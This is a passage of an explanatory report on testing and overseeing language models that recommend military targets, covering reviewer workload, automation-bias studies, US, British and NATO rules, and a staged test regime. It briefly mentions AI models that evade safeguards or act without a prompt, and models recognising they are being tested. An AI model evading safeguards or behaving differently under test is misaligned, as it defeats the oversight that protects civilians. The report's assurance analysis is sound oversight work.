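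A developer can estimate a language model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to its tokens, from a percentage it states, or from how much its answers agree when it is asked the same question several times. RLHF can distort all three estimates, because it can make a model overconfident and its repeated answers more alike.

In the nuclear benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, answers were unanimous on only 43% of the prompts about escalation, so a rule that required unanimity would have sent more than half of the questions to people. It would also have blocked the fewest answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model that chose nuclear use most often. Agreement is useful evidence when errors are random, but a model that reads the same wrong record five times will probably make the same mistake each time.

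*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, recommends run-time assurance because testing and verification cannot anticipate every situation a system will meet. In targeting, however, the monitor, the detector and the abstention rule all pass their doubtful cases to the same people.

### How much time reviewers have

Officials mention human review more than any other safeguard. Lyngaas (2026) reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that Defense Secretary Hegseth told senators, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." How much protection human review gives depends partly on how long people have to make each decision.

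Maven can reportedly process 5,000 targets a day, though no public source gives the number that people review. Reviewing all 5,000 for ten minutes each would take about 833 hours a day, or 70 people on 12-hour shifts. A team of 20, the size of the Army unit that the Georgetown researchers studied, would have under three minutes per target. At ten minutes each, the team could review 1,440 targets and would have to drop the other 3,560 or let them through unchecked.

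Even 70 people would not be enough in practice. With 35 at work at any time, they could finish 210 reviews an hour, barely more than the 208 that arrive on average. If 400 targets arrived in one hour, 190 would be left waiting, and the team would need nearly five days to clear the backlog even if arrivals then returned to the average. Commanders who want quick answers at busy times need many more reviewers than the average workload requires, or they must accept shorter reviews when the fighting is most intense.

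The effect on errors can be large. As an illustration, take 5,000 outputs a day of which 1% are wrong. The catch rates in this table are invented:

| Share of errors that reviewers catch | Errors left per day | Errors left in 38 days |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 190 |
| 30% | 35 | 1,330 |

The model is the same in both rows, so an assessor cannot determine which row applies by testing the model alone. The catch rate is also incomplete without the share of correct outputs that reviewers reject, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. A reviewer who rejects 10% of correct outputs discards 495 of them a day.

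### Experiments on automation bias

People may miss errors even when they have time to find them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested it with 9,000 adults in nine countries, who had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer, usually received advice described as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

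Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the chance of switching was 20% for those who knew least about AI, 25% for those with some background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI produces the most reliance on it.

Switching is an imperfect measure of bias because it includes changing a wrong answer to a right one. In the practice rounds, participants correctly identified an average of 2.65 of five aircraft, little better than the 2.5 expected from guessing, so many of them had good reason to take advice.

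*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier sample. In rounds where participants could check the answer against a guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%, counting trials where the advice was right as well as those where it was wrong. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for factors such as skill in the practice rounds.

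Kahn and her co-authors also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which they interpret as aversion to algorithms. The figure is probably too high. They say they counted only advice that contradicted the first answer, but the 516 cadet trials they counted are close to the total number of easy trials with AI advice. If the count includes advice that agreed with the first answer, people who had no reason to switch are counted as rejecting it.

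The cadets' 8.3% cannot serve as an error rate for reviewers in a targeting cell. About half of the advice in the experiment was wrong, whereas a useful targeting system is wrong much less often, and people check less when a machine is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found significantly more errors from automation bias when the automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. A more accurate model can therefore leave more errors after review. If the model's error rate fell from 1% to 0.5% but the share of errors that reviewers caught fell from 90% to 60%, the errors left would rise from 5 to 10 a day.

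The experiments also covered only mistakes in which people acted on wrong advice, not those in which they overlooked something because the machine raised no alert. The adviser only labelled an aircraft as friendly or hostile. It was not a language model, which can add a page of fluent reasons. Whether reasons help is uncertain. Kahn and her co-authors cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding made misplaced trust more likely.

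The artillery targeter who told Manson of clicking "accept, accept, accept" is the closest public example from Maven itself. He may have been showing automation bias, or he may have learned correctly that the suggestions were usually right. The clicking would look the same either way, so the Army would have to compare the suggestions he accepted with what was at each site to find out. Manson's own view, given in GZERO Media, is that the speed of the process is eroding people's ability to verify.

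### The Patriot shootdowns and the USS Vincennes

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and killed three airmen. The Patriot system tracks objects and tries to tell friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. According to Horowitz and Kahn, failures in both functions contributed to the accidents. An error in the automated aid started the chain of events, and the crews' established practice of relying on the automated settings by default made it worse.

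Kahn and her co-authors recognise that a soldier who follows established practice is not necessarily biased, and that the organisation is at fault if its standing procedures require staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. Training individual operators would not correct this. The same applies when a commander expects an answer from a targeting cell in three minutes.

Distrusting a machine can also cause deaths. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this in favour of their own wrong judgment. Urging the crew to be more sceptical of the system would have made this outcome more likely. Reviewers need a way to tell when the machine is right, which general trust or distrust does not give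 them.

### What improves review

Training is a common proposal for reducing automation bias. Kahn and colleagues note that an international declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, urges states to train personnel for this purpose. West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public, which is encouraging, but Kahn and her co-authors say they cannot definitively attribute the difference to training. The academy selects its cadets, who took part three years after the public and identified 77% of aircraft correctly in practice, compared with 52% for the public. The difference in following wrong advice remained after adjustment for practice scores and knowledge of AI.

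Another finding shows how training could fail. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the description said the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of the time, compared with 4.6%). The academy wants officers to respond to testing in this way, but in the experiment the description had no connection with the accuracy of the advice. A well-trained reviewer who believes an exaggerated test report will trust the model too much.

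Using independent sources has more support. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage people to think critically about the machine's output and verify it independently. In targeting, a reviewer who opens the same wrong database entry as the model will find that it supports the recommendation, while a recent image can contradict the recommendation. At Minab, such evidence existed, but not in the database that informed targeting.

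Designed friction means adding a step that makes it harder to accept a recommendation without thinking. A reviewer might have to write down what a building is before seeing the model's answer, or name the newest source that confirms it. Participants in both aircraft experiments took a step of this kind by answering before they received advice, so staff who see the recommendation first may do worse than the participants did. One extra minute for each of 5,000 targets a day adds about 83 hours of daily work, which would take seven people on 12-hour shifts. It therefore makes sense to add most of the friction where errors would be most serious and delays would do the least harm.

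War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* argues that armed forces cannot maintain their current form of oversight at machine speed and should redesign it. Under its proposal, governments would agree on which judgments to leave to people, and would use AI to improve oversight as well as to speed up targeting. For example, software could fetch the latest image of a site and list every record that contradicts the targeting recommendation. This would save reviewers time, but the model that made the recommendation should not do this work, because it could leave out the same evidence again.

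A unit can test whether any of these measures works for it. Supervisors can mix recommendations they know are wrong into the daily flow, count how many the reviewers catch, and remove the rest before anyone acts on them. They need to plant enough errors for the result to be informative. By the rule of three, reviewers who catch all of 30 planted errors could still be missing up to 10% of errors of that kind.

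## Checking the system against the military rules in force

The rules that bind a unit determine whether it has to test a targeting model at all, and whether it has to plant errors for its reviewers to find. The most detailed US test requirements apply to weapons and mostly don't cover software that only recommends targets. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 covers all AI that US national security agencies adopt, but no current method can prove that a language model meets one of its requirements.

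### Directive 3000.09

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The Defense Department published a revision in January 2023. The directive binds the whole department, including the armed services, and bans no particular weapon. Michael Horowitz, who studied automation bias with Kahn, ran the policy office behind the revision at the time. Breaking Defense quotes him as saying the directive "lays out requirements" for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

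The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires developers to verify hardware and software and to run realistic tests, during development and under operational conditions. A weapon must work as expected in realistic environments against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. Its design must also reduce the chance and consequences of failures that could lead to an unintended attack. These requirements address distribution shift directly, but the directive sets no error rate or confidence level, so a developer could claim to meet it after either 300 or 30,000 trials without a failure.

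When a developer changes a weapon after its first operational tests, the directive requires a regression test to check that critical safety features still work and to identify any new operating states, which the developer must also test. This suits a missile whose software has a written list of states, such as searching, locked on and aborting. An engineer can also follow the rule for the program that checks coordinates or the switch that blocks a recommendation. But a language model has no such list, so when one model replaces another, the engineer cannot list the new states.

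Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. They need a new review if changes to the algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures substantially alter the risk. For a targeting model, several of these can change within the first month of a war. When the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review but not the legal review.

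The directive applies only to weapon systems. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that point out possible targets to an operator or help rank them, which is what Claude reportedly did inside Maven. If a drone carries software that suggests targets to its operator, the software has to go through the directive's tests as part of the weapon. But if the same software runs at a headquarters and an officer passes its suggestion to the operator of an ordinary drone, the department can treat it as decision support, even though the suggestion and any mistake in it are the same.

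CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. That would close the gap but raise the question of where the system ends, since a headquarters may use the same language model to rank targets and to write routine letters. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions. Even a wider definition would not settle which tests to use, because, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out, the directive has no specific test protocols for AI.

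President Trump ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days of 5 June 2026, which set a deadline of 3 September. The deadline passed without any apparent public announcement, and it is unknown what, if anything, has changed. The lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that there is no update, because the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without telling the public. An assessor can work from the 2023 text but should ask the department whether a newer one has replaced it.

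### NSPM-11 and the meaning of "robust"

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) binds the Defense Department (also called the Department of War since September 2025), the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. It replaces a memorandum from the Biden administration. It covers all AI technologies that these agencies adopt, so it applies to decision-support systems as well as weapons. Agencies must assure that the technologies are "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and must carry out rigorous testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV).

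The memorandum defines reliability as working as required "under given conditions", which tests can support. It defines robustness as maintaining "a level of performance" in a variety of circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions", so the robustness requirement extends beyond the operational design domain.

Let $Q$ be the set of conditions that count, $R_q(f)$ the error rate of model $f$ in condition $q$, and $r$ the highest acceptable error rate. A robust model then satisfies

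$$\text{for all } q\in Q:\ R_q(f)\le r$$

The memorandum specifies neither $Q$ nor $r$. If $Q$ means every condition that might arise in a war, nobody can prove the claim for a language model, because no test covers every input it might receive. If $Q$ is a list written by testers, such as a missing radar feed or a database with 5% of its entries out of date, they can test each condition. By the rule of three, 300 independent cases without an error in a condition would support a 1% limit on its error rate. But once the developer adds those conditions to the operational design domain, they are no longer outside it, and the definition again refers to untested conditions.

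The requirement can be read in two ways that make it easier to meet. First, agencies must assure that a system is *designed to be* robust, so a supplier might point to its training method or a few stress tests and not address performance in the field. Second, "a level of performance" need not be the usual level. A system that stops recommending targets when a feed fails still performs at a level, though a much less useful one. The second reading is better for an assessor because some of it can be proved, as it was for the program that checks coordinates.

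*What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* gives separate assessments of the memorandum by Nguyen and Horowitz. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the first chief responsible AI officer of the National Security Agency (NSA), calls the standard precise, but adds that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it. "Precise" is too generous, because the standard gives no number. Horowitz finds more continuity than change from the Biden memorandum. He supports the emphasis on human accountability but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry it out.

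The memorandum requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can materially modify an AI system the agencies depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This provision helps an assessor more than the definition does, because it gives testers a chance to repeat their tests before a change takes effect. The memorandum also calls for rapid onboarding of the most advanced models from several vendors, which makes approved changes more frequent.

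The memorandum leaves the test methods to later documents:

| Task | Who is responsible | Due | What the memorandum leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadmap for computing, which should include an AI test range | White House science adviser and budget director, with other agencies | 3 September 2026 | When the range opens, and whether Congress pays for it |
| Joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance | Defense Department, NSA and director of national intelligence | 3 October 2026 | When publication follows |
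| Standardised TEVV methods | Defense Department through the NSA, and director of national intelligence | 3 October 2026 | How much the public will see |

The October deadline is for submitting the TEVV methods. Two White House officials then review them before publication "where appropriate", and parts may be classified, so agencies could have met the deadline without the public learning anything. Shared methods would let buyers compare the eight vendors, which they can't do if each vendor chooses its own test. On a test range, staff could jam sensors, set out decoys and cut data feeds while the model and its reviewers work. That would be much closer to war than multiple-choice questions are, but it would still test only the conditions the range's builders had thought of.

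Kane and Chaudhry criticise the memorandum because it puts no office in charge of assurance and provides no money for assurance. They also say it sets a one-month deadline for new models, but the published text does not contain that figure. The memorandum creates no enforceable rights, so nobody outside government can use it to sue an agency for fielding a model that isn't robust.

### The 30-day rule and the power to waive tests

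The month comes from the 30-day rule in the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026. The strategy also set up a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements on testing, contracting and hiring unless a statute imposes them. It left the instructions for doing this to later guidance.

Directive 3000.09 is a department policy, not a statute, so on a plain reading such a board could waive its test requirements. The published accounts do not show that it has waived any. An assessor can treat test records, or a signed statement that nobody granted a waiver, as evidence that the tests took place, but not a citation of the directive.

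There is a serious case for speed. Testers designed the old procedures for software that stays fixed for years, and a model that takes a year to approve may be several generations behind by the time staff get it. Kane and Chaudhry think many barriers should have been removed long ago, but they object that a hurried evaluation defeats its purpose. Operators learn not to trust a model whose failures nobody has identified, and then work around it. Hegseth, by contrast, argued in a January speech that moving too slowly endangers the country more than "imperfect alignment" does, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

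The rule creates more work as the number of vendors grows. If each of eight vendors released a new model every three months, the department would receive 32 new models a year, or one about every 11 days. With 30 days for each, testers would be working on two or three models at any time. The rest of the department has not moved at the pace the rule sets. The Pentagon missed its own July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects and, as of August, had not commented on their status.

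The office best placed to do the testing has shrunk. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to judge independently whether weapons work in realistic conditions. In a May 2025 memorandum, Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and end contractor support. The board cannot waive the office's statutory duties, but the law ties compulsory operational tests to major acquisition programmes, and a new model that a vendor supplies as an update to existing software may not count as one.

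A more recent Pentagon instruction shows that the department can write stricter rules for AI output. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes guidance in force since 8 September 2026 for teams that use AI to write code. They must treat AI-generated code as unverified, have a person approve any change to safety-critical functions, and record which models and versions they used. The guidance applies to software development, but a similar record for targeting would have shown which model was running in Maven on a given day, a point on which officials and the BBC's sources disagreed.

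### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

Joint targeting doctrine sets out how US forces choose what to attack, so it applies to staff who use a model's recommendations. The Pentagon approved a new edition in April 2026 but has not released it, so this description relies on NDTV's copy of a report by Bloomberg journalists who reviewed the document. The edition says that humans now initiate actions and that a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" is expected. It adds that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems.

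A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. That reply is compatible with the disputed passages, which are in a chapter on the future. If software selected a target and started an attack while a person only watched, the system would meet Directive 3000.09's definition of an autonomous weapon, and the directive's tests and senior reviews would apply. A force could therefore move from decision support to autonomy with the same model, by letting the software act before a person does, and only then come under the stricter rule.

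The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. It recognises that relying on AI alone raises moral and legal dilemmas that need clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply those guidelines. Bloomberg's account mentions no test that a system must pass.

Another passage suggests that AI could quickly compare data from several platforms to corroborate a target. Targeting experts told Bloomberg that an automatic check against public sources such as Google Maps could similarly flag anomalies for a person to examine. This could catch an error like the one behind Minab, provided the public source is up to date and does not draw on the same record.

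### The Government Accountability Office's review

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the executive branch for Congress. Its *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines how the department applies its "responsible AI" policy in practice. The department counted 378 uses of AI in February 2026. GAO surveyed officials from ten projects, whose tasks included identifying targets automatically, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions, so the review covers decision support as well as weapons.

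Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using their projects operationally. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's six tenets for responsible AI, which include verification and real-time monitoring. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their project continuously after deployment. According to KJZZ, most had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage.

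The six projects are not necessarily the worst of the ten, because a team that looks for risks will find some. The three answers about monitoring are more worrying, because without monitoring, people may not notice when distribution shift lowers a system's accuracy. The figures cannot be extended to all 378 uses, because GAO selected the projects. Even in a random sample of ten, three such answers would be compatible with a true share from about 7% to 65%.

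GAO has firmer figures on the department's own capacity. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 efforts in the 2022 responsible-AI plan were incomplete in April 2026. The division in charge had filled three of its ten posts by February, and officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was being reorganised. A council meant to solve common problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that more collaboration could have eased difficulties they had in that period.

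The tenets date from a 2021 memorandum. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR, the source of KJZZ's report, that the memorandum does not have the force of a department instruction, so a project can depart from the tenets without breaking a rule. GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the division's staffing. The Pentagon agreed to both but had not carried them out by 22 October. The review shows how far the department is organised to find errors, but GAO did not measure any model's error rate.

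### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

Three Democratic senators wrote in September 2026 that the Pentagon's push for AI could be outpacing its governance. In October, Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand proposed the 18-page Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). It would bind AI contractors whose deals with the department are worth $100 million or more, subject to other conditions. The bill was still a proposal when Vincent reported on it on 8 October. If Congress passes it, the defense secretary will have 180 days to issue the regulations.

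Contractors would have to disclose their security practices, who has access to their models, and past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without a prompt. They would have to certify at least every 90 days that this information is still accurate. They would also have to report national security incidents, such as theft of a model, within 72 hours, and serious vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour within seven days of finding that the problem is material.

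The bill would cover language models used for decision support, because it applies to the company rather than the weapon. Under it, the Pentagon could learn of behaviour like that of GPT-6.1 Astra, which an outside tester might miss. But its stated purpose is protection against security risks from contractors, and the duties Vincent lists do not include measuring accuracy in new conditions. The deadlines are also long for targeting. A system that processes 5,000 candidates a day handles 35,000 in seven days, and that period starts only after somebody has found the problem and judged it material. A vendor's report can support a decision to withdraw a model, but the unit needs its own monitor to limit errors before then.

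### British, NATO and international rules

JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (November 2024), binds Britain's Ministry of Defence and its armed forces. It covers AI throughout defence, including software that only advises, and puts into practice the ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022. Under the reliability principle, teams must regularly review and test a system's performance, particularly when the system changes over time or enters a new context. This requirement is more modest than NSPM-11's definition and easier to apply. It calls for new tests when a system moves to a new theatre, but does not guarantee that the old results will hold. Senior officers in each part of defence are responsible for the policy, and their report, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), covers progress since 2024.

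The principles of responsible use in NATO's 2021 AI strategy are political commitments by member governments. They also cover decision support, which matters because NATO bought its own version of the Maven Smart System in 2025. The reliability principle requires explicit, well-defined uses, with testing and assurance "within those use cases" throughout a system's life. It thus limits any claim of reliability to the conditions described, as an operational design domain does. The revised 2024 strategy aims for an alliance-wide TEVV network but sets no error rates.

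Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article binds only states that have joined the protocol, including Britain. The United States has not joined and reviews its weapons under its own policy. Lawyers disagree about whether software that recommends targets is a means or method of warfare. It is reasonable to treat it as one where the recommendations shape what a force attacks, but many states review only weapons. The article prescribes no test, and each state conducts its own review. To cover "some or all circumstances", a reviewer has to ask how the system behaves when sensors fail or buildings change use, and will lack evidence about this, as any other assessor would.

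The European Union's AI Act does not apply to a military targeting system, because Article 2 excludes AI systems placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. A company that sells a general-purpose model commercially in Europe still has duties under the act for that model. Those duties do not include testing it on military targets, and meeting them cannot show how a version tuned for a classified network behaves. Civil aviation and vehicle standards do not bind a targeting system either.

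Government experts at the United Nations have been discussing lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They are to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. Because they work by consensus, one state can block a result. Secretary-General António Guterres has called such weapons "politically unacceptable" and urged a ban. The draft concerns weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention, so even an agreement would probably not cover a model that gives recommendations to an officer. The General Assembly has addressed military AI more broadly since 2024, but its resolutions do not bind states and contain no test requirements.

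China has mostly published positions rather than rules. In a 2022 paper for the same UN talks, it proposed banning autonomous weapons with five characteristics: they are lethal, work without any human control, cannot be stopped once started, strike indiscriminately, and learn beyond what people expected. Few real systems would have all five, and a language model that drafts target lists for a staff officer would not. China's 2021 paper on military AI also calls for human control and compliance with the law of war. No Chinese counterpart to Directive 3000.09 is publicly known, so outsiders cannot tell what tests, if any, a Chinese targeting model must pass.

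## Designing a test regime for models that keep changing

None of these military rules covers how to test a language model that its vendor replaces every few months. Engineers in civil aviation and road vehicles have worked out much of the method, but mostly for models that perform a single task and don't change after approval. Armed forces can borrow their written definitions of operating domains, data requirements and structured safety arguments, but also need a way to repeat the work quickly after each change.

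### What aviation and vehicle standards offer

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. Under this guidance, a developer starts by describing who will use the system, for which tasks, how people and software divide the work, and the permitted range for each condition that matters, such as location or weather. The developer then writes a more detailed operational design domain for the machine-learning component. The range for one condition can depend on another. In a targeting tool, for example, the permitted age of a database record might depend on the type of site, with a limit of five years for a runway and one month for a rented building. The developer also has to consider degraded modes, in which the system does not perform as expected.

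The developer has to collect data that is complete and representative of the domain, and once the model is in service, staff monitor whether its inputs stay within that domain. Inspectors can trace ordinary aviation software back to its requirements, but they can't do this with a trained network. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog article on EASA's newer draft, the agency treats the domain as a "proxy" for this tracing. An engineer who can't identify the rule behind an output can at least establish that the model produced it under declared conditions. This is a poor substitute in targeting, because an old record of a barracks that is now a school still meets every declared condition unless the domain limits the age of records.

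Defining a good domain is also difficult. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about operations into a domain for a neural network.

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. A draft described in *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) covers only supervised models that do not learn after deployment. It also goes no higher than assurance level C on aviation's scale, which runs from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E. EASA's second issue also excludes levels A and B for now. An error that can kill a school full of children would rank as A, so neither document would cover a targeting model unless other parts of the system kept its errors from doing such harm.

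Vehicle engineers put more weight on the argument linking the evidence to the claim of safety. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous vehicles, requires a safety case. *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (UL Standards & Engagement, 2023) describes this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use in a specified environment. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) explains why older car standards, which cover hardware and software faults or functional shortcomings, are not enough for highly automated driving. ISO/PAS 8800, from the International Organization for Standardization, covers AI components in road vehicles, including their data, the safety argument and measures during operation.

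| Document | Status in October 2026 | Model and task it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, second issue | Published March 2024, not binding | "Frozen" at approval, supervised or unsupervised learning, a defined aviation function |
| EASA concept paper, proposed third issue | Comments closed on 12 August | Adds reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems, still for specific jobs |
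| EASA's first proposed AI rules | Comments closed in March; replies still pending in September | Systems that assist people or work with them |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft, due on 31 December after missing a June target | Supervised learning only, no learning in service, a defined aviation function |
| UL 4600 | Third edition, March 2023, still current | Software may change if the developer keeps the safety case up to date; the task is driving |
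| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published December 2024 | A component with a set function in a vehicle |

The date for the joint standard comes from EUROCAE's *WG-114*, which also lists a study of reinforcement learning for mid-2027. In June, EASA (2026) announced the third issue of its paper, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported on the proposed rules. According to the blog article, the new draft would allow ready-made language models only where the consequences of failure are limited.

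A vendor can meet the demand for a fixed model by freezing one version of an RLHF model. But approval would then cover only that version, and the Pentagon wants new versions within 30 days of release. The demand for a narrow task is harder to meet, because staff can ask a language model for anything.

In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) proposes a rule on when tools need approval, which armed forces could adopt almost unchanged. A tool may need no approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it needs approval if people rely on its output without that check. An analyst would meet the verification condition by checking every description of a site against a fresh image and independent records, but not by routinely clicking "accept".

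### Writing the domain and the secret scenarios

No armed force is publicly known to run this whole regime on a language model, but most of its steps exist somewhere. The regime starts with a written domain for each task. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark on which leading models invented content in roughly 27% to 85% of answers to short factual questions, so a good result on one task is weak evidence of performance on another. Describing a site and ranking it against others therefore need separate domains.

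The main choice is how wide to make the domain. A narrow domain takes less testing but leaves more work for people. If 30% of 5,000 candidates a day fall outside it, staff must handle 1,500 a day without the tool. Operators, lawyers and engineers need a few weeks to write the domain. If staff routinely give the tool cases outside the domain, that is a sign it was drawn badly. EASA already recommends that authorities ask applicants what a system should not be used for.

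Testers then build scenarios that cover changes that occur in war: lost sensors, decoys, buildings with a new use, a lower share of real targets, new rules of engagement and a new theatre. With 100 scenarios for each change, the set has 600. If it takes two hours to write each scenario and establish its facts independently of the database, the full set takes 1,200 hours. Using real records makes it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested, though testers can use invented records to cover events that have not happened yet.

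The scenarios have to stay secret, because a vendor that has seen them can train on them. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor receives every question, so testers need a copy on a government network. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports on a US programme that grades models on exclusive data. Testers can detect a leak when the model's score rises on the old scenarios but not on newly written ones of the same difficulty.

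### Attacking the edges of the domain

Next, independent testers try to make the tool fail at the limits of the domain. If the domain requires someone to have confirmed a building's use within the past year, the testers submit one record that is 11 months old and one that is 13 months old. The tool should describe the first site and withhold the second. They also try inputs that meet every written condition but are still misleading, such as a recent record that an analyst copied from an old one.

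Four testers trying to make the model fail for two weeks will work about 320 hours in total. The force has to decide whether to let them see the model's internals and instructions, which helps them find more failures but may give them more access than an enemy would have. The testers report each failure and the effort needed to find it. Their results don't give an error rate for normal use, since ten failures in 500 deliberate attacks do not mean that 2% of ordinary outputs are wrong. If they find no failures, the model may have none, or the testers may have lacked time or imagination.

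Directive 3000.09 already requires tests against an adaptive enemy, but only for weapons. The testers should not report to the office that wants to field the model. The Pentagon's operational test office has that independence by law, though it is much smaller than it used to be.

### Running the tool beside human teams

In a side-by-side trial, the tool receives the same material as a working team, but nobody acts on its output. This tests the tool on real inputs, which no scenario writer can fully imitate, without exposing anyone to its mistakes. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that the proposed third issue of EASA's paper provides for similar "shadow operations", which gather data from real use.

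The team must not see the tool's output, or it may adopt the tool's errors and make the tool look more accurate than it is. Suppose the team and the tool each assess the same 200 sites a day for ten days and disagree on 10% of them. A separate analyst who spends half an hour on each of the 200 disagreements needs 100 hours. This analyst should also check a random sample of the agreements. At Minab, a team and a tool that both read the old record would have agreed that the school was a military site. Checking 5% of the 1,800 agreements at the same pace adds 45 hours.

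Signs of failure are a rising share of disagreements, or checks that repeatedly show the tool is wrong about the same kind of site. This kind of trial cannot show how reviewers will treat the output once decisions depend on it. It also tests the tool only under the conditions of those ten days, which may well fall in peacetime.

### Staged fielding and stopping rules

Fielding a model in stages limits the harm from anything earlier steps missed. Software companies routinely release a new version to a small share of users first, and medical researchers decide before seeing any results what would make them end a trial early. A force could start with fixed sites and no deadline, then add more sites, then shorter deadlines, and finally mobile targets.

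A stage should end after a set number of verified cases rather than after a set time. If a stage requires 300 cases, a model producing 5,000 outputs a day would generate them in under an hour and a half, long before anyone could verify them. With a limit of 50 outputs a day, the stage would last six days, and verifying all 300 at 20 minutes each would take 100 hours.

Suppose the force accepts an error rate of 1% and stops the rollout at the seventh error in 300 cases. The table gives the chance of stopping for different true error rates:

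| True error rate | Chance that the rule stops the rollout |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 3% |
| 2% | about 39% |
| 4% | about 96% |

The rule almost always catches a system four times worse than allowed, but usually misses one twice as bad as allowed. A lower limit catches more bad systems but also stops more good ones. Serious errors need a stricter rule, such as stopping the rollout if the system describes even one protected site as a military target. The force has to set these limits in advance, because a commander who already depends on the tool will find reasons to excuse the seventh error.

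### Incidents and repeated tests

After fielding, staff keep checking a random sample of outputs. EASA's guidance also calls for systems to record enough data for continuous monitoring and accident investigation. In targeting, a useful record would include the model version, its instructions, the sources it read, its output, what the reviewer did and what was later found at the site.

Random sampling is slow to detect a new enemy deception. Suppose a decoy causes 20 wrong outputs among 5,000 a day, and staff spend 33 working hours a day verifying 100 random outputs. They would need about a week to have a 95% chance of seeing even one of these errors, and by then there would have been about 150. Reports from reviewers and units in the field can reveal errors faster, but only if people expect no punishment for reporting a mistake. Zero reports from a busy unit are therefore a warning sign.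 Civil aviation already has compulsory reporting of safety occurrences, and the Banks–Gillibrand bill would require a narrower form of reporting from AI contractors.

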